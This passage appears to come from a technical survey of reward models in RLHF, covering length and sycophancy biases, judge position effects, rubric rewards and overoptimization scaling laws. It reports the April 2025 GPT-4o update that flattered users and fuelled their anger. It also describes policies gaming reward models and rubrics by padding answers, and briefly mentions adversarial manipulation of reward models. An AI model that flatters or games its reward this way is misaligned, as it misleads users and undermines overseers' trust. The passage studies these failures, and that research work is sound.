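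A weak preference in the training data can still affect a reward model. Without ties, choosing the more agreeable response would be right on 59% of pairs in two of the datasets. Choosing the longer response was about as accurate on Stack, and the scores of reward models trained on Stack became strongly linked to length.

Recent reward models still have this problem. Fein and colleagues took questions that each of five reward models could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

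### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When only the correct answer had this hedge, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it, although the hedge gives the reader a useful warning.

### Rewording that keeps the meaning

If a reward model judges content, changing a few words shouldn't change which response it ranks higher. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested this by applying 28 changes to response pairs from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark where one response in each pair is known to be better. The changes included paraphrasing, adding typing errors, putting quotation marks around the text, and encoding the prompt in a simple cipher.

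In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct answer happened to put its result in a LaTeX box and every incorrect answer put it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so its scores had apparently depended partly on the format. Of seven conventional reward models, the one that did best on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes tested.

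Some of these tests are rather artificial. One labels every line of correct code "bad" and every line of incorrect code "good", which might also mislead a person reading quickly. The results for paraphrases and typing errors are more relevant to ordinary use. A change that leaves the ranking intact can still shift the scores considerably, which can affect reinforcement learning.

### RM-Bench

In many test pairs, the better response comes from a stronger language model and is also longer and better formatted, so a reward model can pick it by judging style alone. To prevent this, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) generally used one model, GPT-4o, to write both the correct and incorrect responses in *RM-Bench*. For chat, the incorrect response contained an inserted factual error, which people checked. For mathematics and code, the team sampled several answers and used known solutions or tests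 to find a correct one and an incorrect one. For safety, they paired suitable answers with harmful ones or needless refusals.

GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

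| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Correct, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Correct, detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy measures how well the reward model judges content when both responses have the same style. In the easy comparisons, the correct response has the more elaborate style, while in the hard ones the incorrect response does. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three, so the gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style affects a model's judgments.

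| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 24.9 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% | 56.2 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% | −11.9 |

BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM-Qwen2-7B strongly favours elaborate answers, while SOLAR slightly favours plain ones. The Skywork model had the best average of nearly 40 models in 2024, yet it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons.

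Low hard accuracy can have causes other than bias. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted incorrect ones average 489, so a reader might reasonably prefer a long answer with one small error to a summary that leaves a lot out. That preference is harder to justify in mathematics and code, where a wrong result or a program that fails its tests is a serious fault. The Skywork model's hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

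### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI notes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

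OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who were given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. Within days, the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery and then restored the previous version.

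The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. The metrics OpenAI lists for such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. If flattery earned more approval, it would have raised both the reward and the test results. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment with the new signal removed, so we can't tell how much of the flattery that signal caused. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

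### Adjusting for length

One remedy is to balance the training data so that longer and shorter responses win equally often. When Singhal and colleagues tried this on WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On Stack, accuracy also fell, but the policy trained with a reward model trained on the balanced data beat the policy trained with the standard reward model 57% of the time, and its answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257. On RLCD, balancing barely reduced the correlation.

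Another option is to subtract points for length while training the policy. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without a penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty seems to have caused both changes. A likely reason is that hedging adds length and reward models tend to penalise it anyway, so the policy gained reward in two ways by leaving it out.

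The experiment used one small model, but it shows why checking only the targeted feature isn't enough. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature.

They also retested a method that estimates the overall trend between length and score and subtracts it. The method nearly eliminated the correlation when answers to all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt on AlpacaEval, it left four recent reward models favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length bias than before. This matters for best-of-N sampling, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

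Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation. They averaged its activity on padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction before the model computed its score. In best-of-64 sampling, this reduced the average correlation between score and length for a given prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved length-adjusted win rates for four of five reward models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same technique reduced the penalty for hedging but didn't work well for sycophancy, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

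### Pairs that differ in one feature

Developers can also add training pairs that break the link between a surface feature and being preferred. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected response to include it. They left the chosen response unchanged, so the reward model was trained on pairs in which only the rejected response had the feature.

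Further training on these pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, while disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 percentage points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did, so training them to always prefer the response without it was an overcorrection.

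Training on pairs of responses labelled as ties could keep a reward model from mistaking a surface feature for quality, by teaching it that the feature makes no difference. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes earlier work showing that training on ties reduces reliance on misleading features, and proposes choosing the ties that should help most when the training budget is limited.

### Training on paraphrases

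To make a reward model robust to rewording, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss equal to ten times the squared difference between a response's score and its paraphrase's score. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, reWordBench's changes to the text then lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.6. The penalty also made the model more robust to changes very different from paraphrasing.

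Part of that improvement came from a drop in accuracy on the original questions, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered questions still rose overall, from 54.1% to 57.7%, but it fell slightly on altered safety questions. In best-of-64 sampling and finetuning tests, a language-model judge chose the new reward model's results over the standard one's in up to 59% of comparisons.

### When people want the longer answer

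Some of these features are worth rewarding. A longer answer may contain a useful example, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. Annotators often disagree about how much detail they want. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people favored structured answers about as much as the reward models' scores did. Removing all effects of length and formatting from the score would therefore remove some real preferences.

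This makes a flat relationship between length and reward a questionable goal. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its reward model's average score barely changes with length on mathematics problems. A flat score makes sense if the extra length is padding, but not if longer answers contain more of the necessary working.

Fein and colleagues use a more useful standard, which is that padding a correct answer shouldn't make a reward model score it below an incorrect one. Under this standard, a reward model can still favour detail when the user asks for it. But the standard only applies when answers are clearly right or wrong. In open-ended writing, readers may disagree about whether a passage is padding or explanation, so developers still have to decide whose preference the score should follow.

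## Reward models that write out their judgement

A Bradley–Terry reward model returns a number without a reason, so a developer has to run experiments to find out whether it rewarded an answer's content or its length. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, often with a list of criteria, and writes a critique before giving a score or choosing a response. If one of two medical answers gives a wrong dose, the model can point that out in its critique and then choose the other. Developers can read the critique and edit the criteria to change what the model looks for.

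### How the text becomes a reward

The simplest way to get a reward from a written judgement is to have a program read the score from an agreed place in the text. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model called DeepSeek-GRM gives each response a whole number from 1 to 10. Whole-number scores often produce ties. If the model instead chooses between responses A and B, the reward can be the probability it gives to the token "A" where it states its verdict. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both favour A, but 0.6 shows a weaker preference.

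Another method samples several critiques and adds up their marks. Suppose four critiques give A marks of 7, 8, 7 and 6, and give B marks of 7, 6, 7 and 6. The first critique alone produces a tie, but A wins by 28 to 26 on the totals. An ordinary scalar model returns the same score every time, so running it again doesn't help. Adding up the marks from eight DeepSeek-GRM critiques raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.9% to 70.6%, and using 32 critiques raised it to 71.0%. When a separate scalar model, as large as DeepSeek-GRM, picked out the sounder half of the 32 and only their marks were added, accuracy rose to 72.8%.

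### Training on whether the verdict is right

A preference pair has a label but no critique to imitate. Reinforcement learning gets around this. The model writes a critique and a verdict, and earns +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. Nothing grades the critique itself. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several judgements of the same pair and compares each one's reward with the group's:

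advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If three of four judgements are correct, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct judgement then gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so training makes the wrong one much less likely. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Liu and colleagues therefore removed pairs that a smaller model judged correctly in all three attempts.

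This normalisation can also cancel a reward that developers add on purpose. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) gave a bonus for being right whichever response came first. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct judgement in a group, which also doubled the mean and standard deviation, so the advantages barely changed.

### Two systems from 2025

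DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for judging each prompt before it writes a critique. Without that step, its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%. GPT-4o, however, did no better with principles it wrote itself. It gained 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on two tests when the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, which required knowing the labels.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to sort prompts into two types. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, the model solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its solution. For conversation, it writes a weighted rubric. When asked to compare two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%.

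Both systems first learned to imitate judgements written by stronger models, then learned from their own judgements through reinforcement learning. Each accuracy column in the table uses a different set of benchmarks, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| | DeepSeek-GRM | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Gemma-2-27B | Qwen-2.5-Instruct-32B |
| Judgements to imitate | 186,000 | 8,700 |
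| Examples for reinforcement learning | 237,000 | 64,000 |
| Hardware | 128 A100 GPUs | 32 H100 GPUs |
| Accuracy with one judgement | 69.9% | 81.2% |
| Comparison model | 68.6% (Bradley–Terry) | 77.4% (verdict with no critique) |

Training DeepSeek-GRM took about 35 hours, or roughly 4,450 GPU-hours. With a single judgement, it beat a scalar model trained on compatible data by only 1.3 points. Sampling 32 critiques and filtering them widened the gap to 4.2 points. RM-R1 beat the best scalar model in its comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, by 2.4 points. But that model was trained on different data, so RM-R1's 3.8-point gain over the verdict-only version is better evidence that reasoning helped.

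### Newer judges in 2026

The strongest judge may be the strongest language model. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, with no special training as a judge, was right 86.9% of the time. The best specially trained generative model reached 78.3% and the best scalar model 78.1%, though each had only 8 billion parameters. Letting Opus reason before answering improved its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

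Raychev and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps when a judge is used to train a policy. They trained small Qwen3 models to judge stories, then used the verdicts to train other Qwen3 models with DPO on newly sampled responses. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, according to a larger reference model.

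The reference model also gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When the researchers used a different model to compare the policies' best stories in two of the settings, it chose those from the verdict-only judges' policies in 42 of 80 comparisons, about half. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The experiment is therefore a reason to test simpler judges, but it doesn't show that reasoning does harm.

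Some algorithms expect a score for each response, so verdicts on pairs also have to be converted into rewards. *RRC* (2026) does this by ranking each new response against a set of "anchor" responses. Its results improved with more anchors and with more computation for the judge.

### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can also write the criteria before training, with a separate rubric for each prompt. A judge then checks whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

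reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models use reference answers to write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The models labelled each criterion "essential", "important", "optional" or "pitfall", which the researchers weighted 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A pitfall criterion describes a mistake, and a response earns the weight by avoiding it.

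One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A formula gives a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the deficit too quickly is risky. Suppose answer A does the calculation well but recommends 700 mEq with no warning, while answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk but shows no working.

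| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps, then a reduced dose | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids overlooking the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
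| **Reward** | | **2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher reward, even though every criterion is sensible, because a weighted sum lets good working make up for a harmful recommendation. One alternative is to show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single mark out of ten, so that the judge decides how to weigh the criteria. This worked better overall in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, but it makes the reward harder to trace to particular criteria.

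They tested that version by training a 7-billion-parameter model and grading it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors.

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the response | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
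| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer helped about equally on their own, and a rubric based on the reference answer helped most. Model-written rubrics did as well as human ones, provided the model had a reference answer. In a separate test, removing the importance labels did not lower the score. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning to satisfy checklists. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because models trained with rubrics also improved on multiple-choice science questions.

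The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes earlier work in which using automatic checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better than using either alone.

### Meeting the criteria without improving

A policy can raise its rubric reward without improving its answers. It can exploit a judge that wrongly gives credit for a criterion, or it can meet every criterion while getting worse in ways the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two problems. Stronger judges made fewer mistakes about individual criteria, but even they preferred the trained policy when they used the rubric and the original model when they judged overall quality without it. Rubrics mostly list things to include, so a policy can gain reward by adding material while its answers become less precise, relevant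 or concise.

Researchers have proposed remedies at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the policy's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, so the policy never trains on exactly the same target twice. The paper also measures the problem. A stronger judge from another model family regrades the responses, and the paper counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met.

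### AI annotators and written principles

A language model can also label preference pairs in place of human annotators. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two responses against a written principle, such as avoiding harm, and picks the one that follows it better. Those choices then train a reward model in the usual way. Using a model makes labels much cheaper, but Liu and colleagues note that hand-written principles can be narrow, biased and inflexible.

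People still write the principles and choose the prompts. Human judgements also shaped the annotating model's earlier training, and so affect what it labels as harmful. Sometimes people check the labels too. In Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark, annotators wrote rubrics and a language model scored the answers for tasks that a program couldn't check. People then reviewed each pair of answers, and the team kept only the pairs where the reviewers agreed with the automatic preference. This removes errors, but it may also remove pairs on which lawyers would reasonably disagree.

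Human judgement can also be several steps removed from the policy being trained. Raychev and colleagues trained their reference model on votes on Reddit stories, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. They then used it to label pairs for training the smaller judges, and used those judges to train the policies. Nobody voted on the policies' own stories. Using a model as the annotator also makes disagreement between people harder to see, because asking it the same question repeatedly shows how uncertain the model is, not how many people would choose the other response.

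### Order effects

Judges often pick a different winner when two responses are swapped, though the order shouldn't matter. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that changing the order altered one 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on an instruction-following test by 46.2 points. For two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, the differences on another test were 11.9 and 9.9 points. The paper's own judge, whose training pipeline randomises the order, was much more stable.

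The size of the effect varies widely among newer models. In a test on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for one position. The effect is usually strongest when the responses are close in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026).

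Developers can have the judge compare each pair in both orders and discard pairs with conflicting verdicts, but this doubles the number of judgements. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs with a known better response. When swapping the responses changed the winner, the verdict in the original order was right only 47–51% of the time, as expected when one of the two verdicts must be wrong. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right only 60–69% of the time, so discarding conflicting pairs still leaves many errors.

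Marking responses against a rubric doesn't avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that in rubric-based judging, a choice of ordering that was supposed to make no difference changed the top-ranked response on 15–41% of prompts.

### Favouring a model's own answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Every judge showed this bias, including those whose answers were among the worst. Judges knowing which model wrote each answer didn't explain the bias, so removing the names is unlikely to fix it.

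*CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of this kind when leading models judged whether responses to child-safety prompts were acceptable. That judgement may depend less on taste than ranking eight answers does. In training, self-preference could reward a policy for writing like its judge, which is a reason to check results with a judge from another model family.

### Critiques that don't support the verdict

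A model that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, whatever its critique contains. Some training methods make weak critiques more likely. Liu and colleagues told a model the correct answer before it wrote some of its critiques, and found that these critiques sometimes skipped the reasoning. Chen and colleagues used a similar method to correct about a quarter of the critiques they had collected for RM-R1 to imitate.

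A persuasive critique can also contain errors. In the sickle-cell example, which Chen and colleagues present as high-quality judging, RM-R1 marked one answer down partly for listing vision loss. But sickle-cell disease can cause vision loss by damaging the retina.

The score may also barely depend on the critique. Liu and colleagues built a hybrid reward model that wrote a critique and then computed a scalar score. Averaging the scores from eight critiques improved its accuracy by only 0.3 points, because the scores hardly changed even when the critiques varied a lot.

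*Tampered ML* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. Models had to choose between an original research design and a version with a planted flaw. Even when a model chose correctly in only one of the two presentation orders, its explanation for the correct choice usually identified the flaw (more than 86% of the time for the more capable models and 75.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5). So the critiques were usually relevant, but this doesn't prove that they determined the choice.

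Several new training methods reward a reward model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward only if the verdict is correct and a second model accepts the critique. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares the model's reasons with human ones. *Judging the Justification* (2026) needs no reference explanations. It takes critiques that reach the same correct verdict and trains the model to prefer those that support that verdict better.

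### Cost and when to use a scalar model

A scalar model reads a response once and outputs a score without writing any text, whereas RM-R1's training allowed up to 8,192 tokens for a single judgement. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 judgements, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders, while a scalar model needs only 16 scores. Chen and colleagues suggest saving time by judging one batch of responses while the policy writes the next, though this doesn't reduce the computation.

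The extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy. On tasks with checkable answers, the scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained for comparison was right 66.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%. On programming problems, the scalar model was right 68.8% of the time and DeepSeek-GRM 50.1%, no better than guessing. Sampling and filtering 32 critiques raised DeepSeek-GRM's overall accuracy on the checkable tasks only to 63.2%. Giving it the correct answer raised accuracy to 91.6%, but a developer who has the answer can often use an automatic check instead.

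The result reversed for harmlessness, where DeepSeek-GRM chose the better of two responses 76.1% of the time and the scalar model only 51.0%. On the legal benchmark, the best specially trained models of each kind performed almost equally well. A scalar model is therefore often the better choice for scoring many samples or filtering a large dataset, if it is about as accurate on the relevant prompts. A generative model is easier to justify when the criteria change often, or when a developer needs to see why a response won.

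## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model

A reward model is trained on responses from existing policies, often the reference policy. Optimisation changes the policy, so the reward model then has to score responses that differ from its training data. This is a distribution shift. The reward model helps cause it, because optimisation moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly by mistake.

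### How optimisation magnifies rare errors

The exact solution to the standard training objective is often called the tilted policy:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here r is the score, β is the weight on the KL penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose 999 in every 1,000 responses are ordinary answers worth 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other is fluent nonsense worth −1, but the reward model gives it +1. Nonsense appears in only 0.2% of random pairs, so the mistake would barely lower the reward model's measured ranking accuracy. Yet the tilted policy produces nonsense 0.3% of the time when β is 1 and 96% of the time when β is 0.1.

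If the score is the true reward plus an error, the exponential is the product of two factors, one from the true reward and one from the error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the error factor as an extra tilt, and gives an example in which RLHF makes acceptable answers rarer even though the reward looked predictive in training.

In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified case in which the true reward depends on one hidden direction in the input. They point out that a small average error on the reference policy's responses doesn't guarantee a good tilted policy. Lowering β concentrates the policy on better responses but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only a limited range of β works well. The policy's quality depends on where the errors fall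 as well as how many there are, and a less accurate reward model can sometimes train a better policy.

Best-of-N sampling has a similar effect. Let u be the fraction of possible responses that score below a given one, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at that rank. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the density of the selected rank to write the average true reward of best-of-N as

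V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

With N = 64, nearly half of the selected responses come from the top 1% by score. A flaw confined to that 1% can therefore make the selected responses much worse while hardly affecting the reward model's average accuracy. The formula also implies that a larger N can make results worse only if Q falls over some range of scores, meaning that higher-scoring responses in that range are worse on average.

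### Selecting for noise

According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several ways this can happen to a reward model. The simplest is regressional Goodhart, in which the score is the true reward plus random noise. Choosing the highest-scoring response then selects for favourable noise as well as quality.

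If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in true reward is

gain in score × Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(noise)].

When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in score is real. On average, a response that scores 2 points above the mean has a true reward 1 point above the mean. If the noise has nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth of the gain is real.

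This kind of noise makes the results disappointing, but it can't make the true reward fall. The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means a higher expected true reward, however far the optimisation goes. The true reward can fall only if the noise is of a different kind or the relationship between scores and quality changes.

Gui and colleagues worked out how best-of-N behaves under different kinds of error when the true reward has upper and lower limits. Laplace and Student-t distributions produce extreme values more often than the normal distribution does.

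| Error in the score | True reward of the very highest-scoring responses | Best-of-N as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Close to the best possible | Keeps improving |
| Laplace, independent of quality | Above average but below the best | Levels off |
| Student-t, independent of quality | Average | Can rise, then returns to the average |
| Normal, but largest for bad responses | Below average | Can end up worse than a random choice |

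When errors follow a Student-t distribution, an extreme score gives almost no information about quality, because a huge error is a far more likely explanation than a slightly better response. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which optimisation stays useful if the true reward has a heavier tail (produces more extreme values) than the error. As the error's tail becomes relatively heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

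A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses mistakenly scores 1,000 and the rest score about 0. A policy that gives that response once in a thousand times raises the average score by about 1, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.006 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high scores while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and doing no better than it.

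They then checked whether real reward models have such tails. Scores from two open models mostly looked close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of over 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.03. This failure is therefore unlikely for the models they tested, though they could search only a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

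Errors without heavy tails can still do harm if their size depends on the response's true quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is above 1 or below −1, but in between it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but responses that score 2 have an average quality of 0.88, while those that score 3 average only 0.45, because most scores of 3 come from middling responses with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why the gold reward falls in the experiments described below.

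### Leaving the region of the data

The relationship between score and quality can also change as optimisation changes the policy's responses. If longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, a reward model that favours length will be accurate for answers of ordinary length. But a policy trained on its scores can keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped improving them. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart, and mention that in other experiments they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

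Collecting more comparisons of ordinary answers would reduce random noise in the scores, but it wouldn't show when making an answer longer stops improving it. Finding that out requires comparisons of longer answers, which the reference policy rarely writes.

Gao and colleagues also consider adversarial Goodhart, in which a policy manipulates the reward model. They thought their policies were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not extend to policies that could.

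### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring how quality changes during optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. They used the score from the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

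The proxy reward rose throughout, but the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the starting policy's average reward set to 0, the gold reward R followed these formulas:

- **Best-of-N:** R = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, while a larger β makes it turn down sooner. This β is different from the weight on the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward to selecting for noise. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure the two causes separately.

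The team chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting point, because its slope there would be infinite.

### Where the gold reward peaks

For best-of-N, the gold reward is αd − βd², where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), so the reward peaks at α²/(4β), when the KL divergence is α²/(4β²).

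With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-N reaches this divergence at about 1,400 samples, according to the formula for its KL divergence. The table shows how the gold reward would change with N.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 1.25 |
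| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 |

Sixteen samples give about 79% of the largest possible gain in gold reward, and going far past the peak lowers the reward only slightly. The gold reward would not return to 0 until 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples. With these numbers, best-of-N is more likely to waste computation than to ruin the answers. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would be twice as high and would occur at four times the KL divergence.

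For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). This training can reach much larger KL divergences than best-of-N, so it can take a policy well past the peak without an enormous number of samples.

### What changed the curve and what didn't

Larger reward models were harder to exploit. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

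More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons did.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gave better answers before optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from it. But the gold rewards of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy therefore didn't exploit the reward model more, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

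Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though it raised the proxy reward. The penalty mainly made the policy stop changing sooner, much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits each update, which restrains the policy even without an explicit penalty.

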